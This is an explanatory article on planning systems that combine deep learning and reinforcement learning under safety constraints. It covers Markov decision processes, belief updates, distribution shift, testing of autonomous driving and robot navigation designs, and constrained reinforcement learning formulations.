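# Combining deep learning and reinforcement learning for planning under constraints, and validating the result

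## What these systems are and how a planning problem is described

Many planning systems combine deep learning with reinforcement learning. A deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, turns sensor data or records into an estimate of the present situation or a forecast. A rule called the policy then uses this information to choose the next action. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The system has to plan within limits on safety, energy, time or law. For example, a car has to reach its destination without hitting anyone, and a drone has to land before its battery is empty.

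Self-driving cars are the most familiar example, and the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) draws on work with drones and legged robots. Researchers have also trained policies for electricity grids, as in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), for dispatch and stock control in logistics, and for medical treatment that adapts to the patient. Working deployments are rarer than the research suggests. Outside games, language models and robotics, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few field applications, and fewer with adequate documentation. Part of the reason is that trial and error can be expensive or harmful. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that a policy beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo partly because the game is an accurate simulator, where crashes do no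 damage. It also lists healthcare among the settings where reinforcement learning is far more difficult.

### What each part contributes

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines supervised learning as training on examples that each come with the right answer, such as an image labelled "pedestrian". Training adjusts the network's parameters until it can label new images. If the network labels one image wrongly, that has no effect on which image comes next.

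Reinforcement learning deals with decisions whose effects unfold over many steps. It is hard to label the right action at each step, because that depends on what happens afterward. For example, a car that holds its speed half a second too long may show no sign of trouble until two seconds later. The learner therefore works from the sum of rewards over a whole run. The policy is usually a neural network too, so the two parts differ more in their training and their job than in the kind of model they use.

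A pedestrian detector cannot decide whether to brake, so a driving system also needs a policy, which relies on information about the road to choose well. In a typical system, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the perception layer finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and the prediction layer forecasts their paths several seconds ahead. The planner uses those forecasts, a map and the car's location. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that imitation of recorded driving is still the dominant method for training planners, and that reinforcement learning helps most with interaction and with recovery from the policy's own errors.

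### A car approaching a crossing

A car approaching a pedestrian crossing shows how the parts fit together. The car travels at 10 m/s and the crossing is 30 m away. A detector reports pedestrians, a predictor estimates whether they will cross, and every 0.5 s a policy picks one of three actions: go, slow or stop. "Stop" means braking at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which here is 100/10, or 10 m. If the car holds its speed until the policy chooses "stop" and the brakes respond at once, the outcome depends on when the policy makes that choice, as follows.

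| Time | Distance to the crossing | Result of braking from this moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | Car stops 20 m short |
| 0.5 s | 25 m | Car stops 15 m short |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | Car stops 10 m short |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | Car stops 5 m short |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | Car stops exactly at the crossing |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | Car reaches the crossing at about 7 m/s |

The policy has five chances to stop in time, and the last of them leaves no margin at all.

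### The Markov decision process

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as an interaction between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s.

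Those probabilities must depend only on the present state and action. This condition, called the Markov property, means that the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. At the crossing, the state has to include the car's speed as well as its distance, because a car 10 m away can only just stop in time at 10 m/s but needs only 2.5 m at 5 m/s. The state also has to include the pedestrian's position and movement.

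The agent's aim is a large total reward over time. If a run has no fixed end, the usual total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give γ a concrete reading: the expected total is the same as if the run ended after each step with probability 1 − γ. The best expected total from a state s, written V(s), satisfies

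V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads to s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The best action is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. If there are few states and T and R are known, a computer can solve the equation directly. Reinforcement learning is for problems where the learner has to discover T and R by acting.

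The reward has to express the goal itself. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. A car rewarded each time it braked near a crossing would brake even when the crossing was empty. Safety can be included as a large negative reward for a collision. It can also be a separate limit on expected cost, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process.

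### When the policy has only an estimate

A Markov decision process allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but none about the present state. Real sensors do not meet that condition. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore use the partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. They split the agent in two. A state estimator keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state of the world, and the policy chooses an action from that belief. After action a and observation o, the estimator computes the new belief by Bayes' rule:

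b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, given the old belief b. The factor O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o if s′ is the true state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the chance that someone is on the crossing is 20 per cent. The detector reports 90 per cent of the people who are there, and gives a false report in 5 per cent of the frames when nobody is. If a frame arrives with no report, the chance that someone is there falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6 per cent. A policy that acted on the most probable state, an empty crossing, would drive on. But if the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting someone and 5 for an unnecessary stop, the expected penalty is about 26 points for driving on and at most 5 for stopping. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues reject the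 single most probable state as a general basis for action and say the policy must also take into account the degree of uncertainty.

Timing also matters, because acting can bring in new information. At 30 m, the car can safely hold its speed for another half second because it can still stop later, and the next frame may settle the question. At 10 m, it can't safely wait.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's sensing hardware. By the same rule, a separately trained detector is part of the policy's environment. If engineers replace the detector, the policy faces a different decision problem, even though the street and the car have not changed.

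### Distribution shift

The belief calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Suppose fog cuts the detector's success rate from 90 to 50 per cent, but the estimator still uses 90. After a frame with no report, the true chance that someone is on the crossing is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.76), about 12 per cent, but the estimator calculates 2.6 per cent. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system is used and those in which it was trained or tested.

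The National Academies' committee says that, as a result, nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. Coverage is hard to define because two images of the same street can differ in nearly every pixel. Existing methods also struggle to decide whether a new input falls within the coverage.

A policy's own actions can cause a distribution shift, just as a change in the weather can. Guan and colleagues describe how this happens to planners that imitate recorded human driving. The recordings contain the situations that competent drivers get into. Once the policy strays a little from what the drivers did, it reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to err again. These errors can compound until the car leaves its route or crashes. Better accuracy on the recordings does not remove the problem, because they contain few of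 these situations.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a finished system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need in its real setting. NASA, the US space agency, verifies a system against each "shall" statement in the requirements and validates it against its intended purpose in its intended environment.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, engineers might prove that the policy always meets the requirement that the car shall stop before the crossing whenever the detector reports a pedestrian at least 10 m ahead. The proof would also hold for a car whose detector never reported anyone. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, point out that specifications contain mistakes because people write them. Validation against real needs takes human judgement, so people can disagree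 about the result.

Verification by testing can reveal faults, but it cannot guarantee their absence unless the tests cover every case. Pezzè and Young illustrate this with a one-line function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so testing them all at one per nanosecond would take nearly 600 years. (They give 30,000 years because of an arithmetic error.) A camera image has vastly more possible values than two such numbers, and the correct output is also harder to specify, because no formula defines what a pedestrian looks like.

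### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data, so its actions do not change what happens next. A closed-loop test runs the system in a simulator or on a real road, where its actions affect what follows. A common open-loop measure for driving is displacement error, the distance between the positions the planner proposes and those the recorded driver reached.

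In a hypothetical recording, a human driver sees a pedestrian and begins to brake at 5 m/s² when the crossing is 20 m away. At the same point, the policy under test picks "go". Half a second later, the recorded car is 15.6 m from the crossing at 7.5 m/s, while the policy's car would be 15 m away at 10 m/s. The displacement error is only about 0.6 m, but the human driver could still stop 10 m before the crossing, and the policy's car only 5 m before it. The open-loop test then moves on to the next recorded frame, in which the car has already slowed because the human braked. In a closed-loop test, the car would still be travelling at 10 m/s, and the policy would have to choose its next action at that speed.

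For this reason *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as supporting evidence only. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cannot measure how errors build up, how other road users respond or whether the policy can recover. Guan and colleagues add that a planner can do well on such tests by relying on the car's own motion signals while making little use of its cameras. Displacement error also counts a path that differs from the recorded one as a mistake, even though it may be safer.

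### From the parts to the whole

Safety requirements usually concern the whole system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a machine as a physical process, a controller and a learned perception module in a loop. It defines safety by a set of states that the complete system must never enter, without reference to the perception module's accuracy. In the crossing example, that set contains every state in which the car is moving over the crossing with a person in its path.

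*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) analyses a similar example to the crossing, in which a car's controller sets its speed from the output of an error-prone classifier. A classifier tuned to miss fewer pedestrians, but with more false reports, made the car more likely to stop when no pedestrian was there. With the same classifier, that probability also changed with the car's initial speed, so the classifier's scores alone did not determine how the car behaved. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) goes further and calls it inadequate to check neural components in isolation when the specification applies to the closed loop.

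Suppose the detector finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of recorded images, the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time about who will cross, and the policy has hit nobody in 10,000 simulated runs that supplied it with the true state. These separate results don't establish the chance of a safe crossing when the parts work together. Multiplying the first two figures, which gives 94 per cent, ignores the many errors that do no harm because the policy would have stopped anyway or a later frame corrects the error. Errors can also occur together. Rain can degrade the detector and the predictor at once, and a detector that misses someone in one frame may miss the same person in the next. The simulated runs contained no detector errors, so they didn't test how the policy responds to them.

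## Choosing the layers and what passes between them

Engineers can connect a detector, a predictor and a policy in several ways. The perception layer can pass its description of the scene straight to the policy, or a predictor and a policy can together guide a search through possible futures. A classical route planner can set checkpoints for a learned policy to follow. Engineers can also train all the layers together and pass learned vectors between them, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The choice determines which intermediate results a tester can read and what information never reaches the later layers.

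### Perception that feeds a policy

In the simplest layout, the policy acts directly on the perception layer's description of the scene. A tester can compare this description with the true scene. After a collision with a pedestrian, the tester can use the log to tell whether the perception layer missed the pedestrian or the policy chose a bad action despite a correct description.

The policy can use only what is in the description it receives. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) gives a driving policy an overhead image of the road, 192 pixels square. At five pixels per metre, the image covers about 38 m by 38 m. It shows the drivable area, the route, lane markings, traffic lights and stop signs, and marks each vehicle and pedestrian as a box at four moments over the last 1.5 s. The policy also receives six numbers that give the car's speeds, steering, throttle, brake and gear.

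This picture shows a pedestrian as a box with a short history, so the policy gets no information about whether the person is looking at the car or at a phone. The picture also leaves out the detector's certainty, so a doubtful detection looks the same as a sure one. The calculation at the crossing, where a 2.6 per cent chance of a pedestrian justified stopping, would be impossible with this input.

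Separate training is also a problem because a detector's score usually counts all objects of a class alike, so engineers can raise it by improving detection of parked cars that never affect the plan.

Lim and colleagues built PlanRL as an expert for other driving networks to imitate. They draw its picture from the simulator's own records, so the picture has no detection errors and their results apply only to the policy half of the layout.

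The policy's output also matters for inspection. Most earlier reinforcement-learning experts of this kind output steering, throttle and brake values. PlanRL's policy instead outputs a forward acceleration, between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s², and a sideways offset of up to 3.5 m from the route. Ordinary code turns these two numbers into a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. The code first limits the sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². A car with no sideways speed can then move at most 1.5 m sideways in the one second the trajectory covers, so the code reduces an offset of 3.5 m to 1.5 m. It then fits a smooth curve, and a simple controller steers the car along it.

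A tester can see from the trajectory where the car should be a second later, but not from a throttle value. But at 6 m/s, the maximum speed in PlanRL's reward, a car braking at 3.2 m/s² needs almost two seconds to stop, so a one-second trajectory covers only about the first half of that time. The check on sideways acceleration covers only the car's motion, so a path through a pedestrian would pass it.

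Lim and colleagues compared PlanRL with Roach, an earlier policy that has the same network design but outputs controls. On 76 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, PlanRL finished 67 per cent without a serious infraction and Roach finished 59 per cent. PlanRL got stuck 0.04 times per kilometre and Roach 0.12 times, but both hit other vehicles 0.31 times per kilometre. In a smaller test with dense traffic, PlanRL hit other vehicles less often than Roach, 0.09 against 0.38 times per kilometre in one town and 0.58 against 0.94 in another, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

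On the 76 routes, a hand-written emergency-braking rule prevented more vehicle collisions than the new output format did. It cut them to 0.14 per kilometre for both policies, although PlanRL then got stuck more often. Because the rule raised PlanRL's success rate only from 67 to 70 per cent, Lim and colleagues infer that the policy already brakes well enough without it. But the rule also halved PlanRL's collision rate, which is evidence against that.

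### A predictor and a policy that guide a search

A trained policy picks its action in a single pass through the network. A search program first simulates several possible futures, which takes longer but examines the consequences in the current scene. Some designs combine the policy with model predictive control, which recomputes a short optimal plan at every step. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) uses the policy network to speed up a search over belief states.

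Their car knows its own state and sees the positions of pedestrians who are not hidden behind something, but it does not know where they are going. The model assumes no sensor noise. At each time step HyPlan works as follows:

1. A prediction network forecasts the paths of the other road users.
2. A classical path planner marks those paths as costly on a map and finds a short, safe path to the goal. This gives the steering angle.
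3. A search chooses the speed. From the present belief it branches into three actions (accelerate, maintain, decelerate), then into the observations that might follow, and so on, forming a tree of possible future beliefs.
4. For each new belief in the tree, the policy network estimates the total future reward. The search uses this estimate as an upper bound, U, and calculates a lower bound, L.
5. Where the two bounds are close, the search stops exploring that branch. It then passes the values back up the tree and picks an action for the present step.

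Stopping early in this way is called pruning, and it depends on how consistent the network's estimates are. HyPlan runs the network ten times on the same belief, each time with random parts switched off. If the ten estimates agree, the confidence φ is close to 1, and if they scatter it is close to 0. The lower bound is

L = (1 − φ)L₀ + φU

where L₀ is a hand-written, pessimistic value based on the penalty for a collision. The gap between the bounds is therefore U − L = (1 − φ)(U − L₀). Suppose U is 10 and L₀ is −90. With no confidence the gap is 100, and the search goes on. With φ at 0.9 the gap is 10, and a search that stops at any gap below 20 ends there. On an open road, where the network has learned that nothing can go wrong, the search can stop after one step.

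U is a network's estimate, which can be wrong, so it is not a true upper bound. If the estimate is both too high and too confident, the search stops before it reaches the crash. To reduce this risk, Pfaffmann and colleagues measure the network's errors on a separate set of scenes and correct its estimates and confidence accordingly. HyPlan was fastest and least safe without the correction, and slowest and safest with the correction but without pruning. Pruning therefore makes HyPlan somewhat less safe, although they present it as a way to save time without compromising safety.

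They tested HyPlan on about 23,000 CARLA scenes in which a pedestrian crosses the road, sometimes from behind a parked car. A German accident study had identified the underlying scenarios as the most critical. Half the scenes served for the test, with these results for HyPlan and three of the six alternatives:

| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
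| Search without learning (IS-DESPOTp) | 18.43% | 18.94% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Policy without search (NavPPO) | 14.64% | 10.24% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| Search guided by another learned model (LEADER) | 12.64% | 16.67% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.36% | 8.04% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan crashed less often than the search or the policy alone. Its crash rate was 0.28 percentage points lower than LEADER's, a difference that chance could produce in a test of this size, but it had far fewer near misses. HyPlan also took the longest to reach the goal, which Pfaffmann and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. Some of its advantage may therefore come from driving slowly rather than from looking ahead better. The car also keeps moving during the 161 ms of computing time, covering 1.6 m at 10 m/s. HyPlan still crashed in about one scene in eight, but the scenes are deliberately dangerous,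 so this isn't the rate to expect at ordinary crossings.

This layout lets a tester inspect the predicted paths, the cost map, the planned path, and the bounds and confidence for every belief in the tree. But HyPlan's tree is small. It examined about 16 beliefs per decision and looked about two steps ahead on average, while the search without learning examined 543 and looked nine steps ahead. HyPlan judges what happens later mostly from the network's value estimate, which is a single number without an explanation. The network forms that estimate mainly from an 84 by 84 pixel picture, which is too coarse to show small differences in position. The search also assumes that other road users walk straight to their goals, so it does not model a pedestrian who turns back halfway.

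### A route planner above a learned policy

Policies trained to avoid moving people often fail on long trips because they get stuck behind buildings. Classical planners find long routes easily but do not react to people who are not on the map. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) presents HMP-DRL, in which a classical planning layer finds the route and a learned policy layer avoids people.

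The upper layer divides a 200 m by 200 m map into 10 cm cells and marks each as free or blocked. It then runs A*, a search algorithm that expands the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. A* finds the shortest route on the grid, if a route exists and the estimate meets standard conditions. The program places a circular checkpoint of 5 m radius every 15 m along the route.

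The lower layer is a learned policy. It receives the next two checkpoints, each as four numbers (the distance, two offsets and the radius), along with the position, speed, size and type (adult, child, bicycle or static obstacle) of everything nearby. Every quarter of a second it chooses between stopping and 80 combinations of speed and direction. In training it received a reward of 0.3 for each new checkpoint and 3 for reaching the goal, and penalties for collisions, with the largest for collisions with children.

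A tester can check the route before the robot moves, because every cell on it is either free or blocked. But the policy receives the route only as a pair of circles, with no information about why the route bends. The policy also passes nothing back up, and HMP-DRL computes the route only once per trip, so if a fence blocks a street that the map shows as open, the policy cannot trigger a new route.

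Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky trained and tested the robot in a simulator built from street maps of a large European city. Each test trip began with four adults, four children and four cyclists nearby, and new ones appeared every 20 s. HMP-DRL had a success rate of 0.836, against 0.649 for EB-CADRL, an earlier policy by the same researchers that has no route planner, and 0.524 for another policy, SARL. Its collision rate was 0.123. In numbers of trips out of 1,000, with the trips that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision counted as out of time, the results were:

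| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMP-DRL | 836 | 123 | 41 |
| EB-CADRL | 649 | 128 | 223 |
| SARL | 524 | 289 | 187 |

Almost all of HMP-DRL's improvement over EB-CADRL is in the last column. The route planner stopped the robot from getting lost. The difference in collisions is five trips in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. Collisions with children fell from 15 to 4, but collisions with static obstacles rose from 47 to 56, even though the A* route avoids every obstacle on the map. Because the policy does the steering, checking the route does not show that the robot will keep clear of walls.

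The policy also had to learn to use the checkpoints. When Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky retrained it with the same checkpoint numbers as input but no reward for reaching them, only 615 trips succeeded.

HMP-DRL is clearly better than both baselines at reaching its goal, but it collided on about one trip in eight. At that rate, a company making 100 deliveries a day would have about 12 collisions daily. To call the robot safe, someone first has to decide how many collisions, and how severe, are acceptable in stated operating conditions, because a comparison with two other policies does not set that limit.

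The collision rate depends heavily on the operating conditions. With three people and cyclists around the robot instead of twelve, HMP-DRL collided on 17 trips in 1,000. The simulated people could not see the robot and never stepped aside, which makes the test harder than most real streets. But the simulator also gave the policy everyone's exact position, speed and type, which no real sensor does. The test therefore does not show whether the robot would collide more or less often on a real pavement.

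### Layers that learn together

In the layouts above, a person decided what passes between layers. Engineers can instead leave that decision to training. They connect the layers into one network, compare its final output with the desired one, and send the error backwards through all the layers. Training then adjusts what each layer passes on to suit the layers after it. A pedestrian's vector might hold the angle of the head or the position of the legs, if that helps the planner. This loses less information, but a tester who inspects the vector sees only numbers.

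One remedy is to make the network write its intermediate results in readable form. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in AutoDrive-P3, which they built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Given camera images, the model writes the important objects and their positions, then what it predicts each will do, then the car's path. For reinforcement learning, it writes eight answers per scene, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward gives half its weight to the plan, a fifth each to detection and prediction, and a tenth to correct formatting.

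In open-loop tests on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, rewarding the intermediate steps improved the plan. When the model was trained only by imitation, an average of 0.17 per cent of planned paths ended in a collision. Reinforcement learning on the plan alone reduced this to 0.12 per cent, and rewarding all three steps reduced it to 0.06 per cent. The detection score also rose, from 0.33 to 0.64.

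A tester can read AutoDrive-P3's list of objects, but the model still has the camera images when it writes the path, so it may use something in the images that is not on the list or ignore something on the list. Ye and colleagues also report that the model hallucinates in its reasoning. Even on a data-centre chip, it produces only about one answer per second, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 10 m.

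Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses both learned vectors and readable outputs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three main parts. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar (laser distance measurement) and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects along with learned vectors. A vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. A decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate maps and trajectories for the car. A separate on-board layer checks the trajectories.

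The first two parts are separate largely because of speed. A large language model is too slow to respond when a person steps out from behind a parked car, and it also judges exact positions poorly. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the encoder handles such cases by splitting the scene into objects and locating each one precisely with lidar.

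Waymo trains the whole system end to end, so errors in the planned trajectory also change the encoder. Alongside the vectors, the system produces readable outputs (objects, their attributes and the layout of the road), which Waymo's engineers use to check the car's plans, build simulations and produce rewards for reinforcement learning. A tester can compare the object list with the true scene to find detection errors, just as in the simplest layout. But the list can't fully explain a bad trajectory, because the decoder also works from the vectors, which can be wrong even when the list is correct.

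The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as teachers and trains smaller student models to reproduce what they do, a method known as distillation. The students have the same arrangement of parts. Because a student does the driving, any test of the teacher has to be repeated on the student, which may not have learned some of the teacher's rarer responses. Waymo's description gives no error rates for the separate parts or for what distillation loses.

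### One network or several parts

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, prefer a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving decisions. People usually call this an end-to-end system, but the term covers two designs. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida distinguishes monolithic systems, which engineers train in one go without dividing the task, from modular ones, which consist of smaller networks trained together. Waymo's system is modular. The companies therefore agree on training the layers jointly, but disagree about whether the network should have separate parts with readable outputs and how much protection hand-written rules should provide.

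In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, explained why the company replaced separate modules with a single network. He conceded that the modular system was much easier to debug, but the engineers found it very hard to write human preferences into code. For example, a car can avoid a large puddle by crossing into the oncoming lane, but nobody knows how to weigh the puddle against the risk of crossing. Separating perception from planning also loses critical information, especially about uncertainty. And a single network takes a predictable time to run, unlike code with many branches.

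The argument from human preferences is a stronger objection to hand-written planning cost functions than to separate layers, because a modular system can also have a learned policy. The loss of information at the boundary is a stronger objection to the simplest layout, where the policy receives only boxes, than to Waymo's design, which passes learned vectors along with the object list.

Elluswamy addresses the debugging problem by having the same network produce extra outputs on request, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, the positions of objects or an explanation in words. Elluswamy thinks these give some assurance about safety, but added that only the control actions matter in the car. If the network marks a pedestrian correctly in an extra output, it can find the pedestrian in the images, but its braking decision may not have depended on that. Elluswamy also said that the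 network can easily pick up accidental correlations when it reduces thirty seconds of camera video, about two billion units of data, to a steering and an acceleration value. To counter this, Tesla selects rare and difficult events from its customers' cars for training.

Wayve puts more weight on unfamiliar situations. In TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argues that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its designers did not foresee. Wayve also points to how well its network copes with new places. According to a funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the system has driven in more than 500 cities without being adjusted for any of them. This is good evidence of breadth, but it does not show how often the system made dangerous mistakes.

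In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo rejects both the old approach of many small modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and the pure end-to-end network. It argues that nobody can maintain the many modules at scale, and that people cannot easily find out how an end-to-end network reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's on-board software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car cannot reload the answer. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network makes it very easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Each part of Waymo's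 own system has a known job, so engineers can test it separately, for instance by checking that the encoder finds every object in a scene.

Waymo's experience makes its view worth taking seriously, but neither its post nor the interview gives figures for the end-to-end systems it tried. The 200 million miles reflect the whole service, including its lidar, detailed maps, on-board checks and choice of cities, so they cannot show how much the division into parts contributed. As Axios points out, Waymo also has a commercial interest, because the standards it recommends favour a company with years of driving data. Tesla and Wayve have a similar interest in the opposite conclusion, since their appeal to investors rests on having a newer approach. A fair test would compare the two designs with the same sensors, training data, roads and on-board checks, and none of the three companies has offered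 one in these statements.

The companies' systems may differ less than their arguments suggest. Understanding AI notes that without its sensor encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's, and that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which the company has said little. The chipmaker Nvidia combines both approaches. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), from the Japanese business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版, reports that Nvidia's design runs a classical driving program beside a reasoning model, which Nvidia shrinks from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in a car. The program and the model each produce a trajectory, and another layer chooses between them.

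Carmakers that buy these systems have to judge them without a direct comparison. Nissan plans to put Wayve's software in a van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. In July 2026, TimesLIVE reported that Nissan's engineers were still assessing Wayve's approach to safety.

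## Writing the constraints the policy must keep

Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky penalised their delivery robot for each collision but set no limit on how often it could collide. An engineer who wants such a limit can write the task as a constrained Markov decision process. At every step the environment returns a cost c as well as a reward r, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its total cost stays within a limit d. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

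maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Each sum covers the steps of one run, and E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Many versions also discount later costs by the factor γ. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station. The cost is the energy used at each step, and the limit is the energy in the battery.

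A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but would have to decide in advance how much weight to give it. If a collision subtracts 1,000 points, a policy scores higher by colliding whenever that saves more than 1,000 points' worth of time. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated test tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) prefer an explicit limit because the training algorithm then has to find the weight.

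### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms find that rate by the Lagrangian method. Write J_r for the policy's expected total reward and J_c for its expected total cost. Training maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where the penalty weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price, and repeats. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give the standard adjustment:

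λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size. If the policy's cost is 8, the limit is 5 and the step size is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3. A weight of 1 becomes 1.3, so an action that adds one unit of cost must bring at least 1.3 units of reward to be worthwhile. If the cost then drops to 3, the weight falls by 0.2.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC* that once the policy is under the limit, the lower weight lets the reward dominate again, which can push the policy back over. The cost then oscillates around the limit during training, so engineers who stop training at a fixed time may keep a policy that exceeds it. They therefore have to measure the final policy's cost separately.

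### What an average hides

Suppose the limit is 5. One policy costs exactly 5 in every run. Another costs nothing in 95 per cent of runs and 100 in the rest, which also averages 5. Both comply, although the second has a disaster in one run out of twenty. Other kinds of limit separate them:

| Limit | Costs 5 in every run | Costs 100 in 5% of runs, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 5 | 5: complies | 5: complies |
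| Cost above 5 in at most 1% of runs | 0%: complies | 5%: fails |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs at most 5 | 5: complies | 100: fails |
| Cost at most 5 in every run | Complies | Fails |

A limit on the probability of violation controls how often runs go wrong but not how badly. If the disasters cost 1,000 instead of 100, the second row of the table would not change. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this kind of limit as

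P(the state stays in the safe set throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ

They note that a suitable limit on average cost can imply this probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent. Suppose every step in an unsafe state costs 1. Any run with a violation then costs at least 1, so an average cost of at most 0.01 means that at most 1 per cent of runs contain a violation. But a policy that enters an unsafe state in 1 per cent of runs and stays there for ten steps has an average cost of 0.1, so it fails the cost limit even though it meets the probability limit.

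It also matters whether the probability applies to a step or to a run. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), a paper on spacecraft that capture tumbling objects, favours a limit on each step. Even a limit of 1 per cent per step allows a violation in 63 per cent of runs of 100 independent steps, which is 50 seconds for a car that decides twice a second.

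The third row of the table limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst ε share of runs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests it for medical treatment, where rare but severe side effects matter more than the average. Keswani and colleagues show that if costs are never negative, limiting the average cost to d guarantees only that the worst ε share averages at most d/ε. With a limit of 5, the worst 5 per cent of runs could therefore average as much as 100, the figure in the table. The average cost of the worst runs is also harder to estimate than the overall average. Their error bound divides the error of the learned cost distribution by √ε, which multiplies it by about 4.5 for the worst 5 per cent.

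The strictest kind of limit applies to every run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1

leaving out the discount factor. This is a hard constraint.

### How the limit changes the best policy

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), one action earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the policy can repeat it any number of times before stopping. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If only the average damage is limited to 5, another policy is equally good: at each step it takes the action with probability 5/6 and otherwise stops. Both policies earn 5 on average, so training under the average limit doesn't favour the steadier one, even though the other does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of its runs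 and 10 or more in about 16 per cent.

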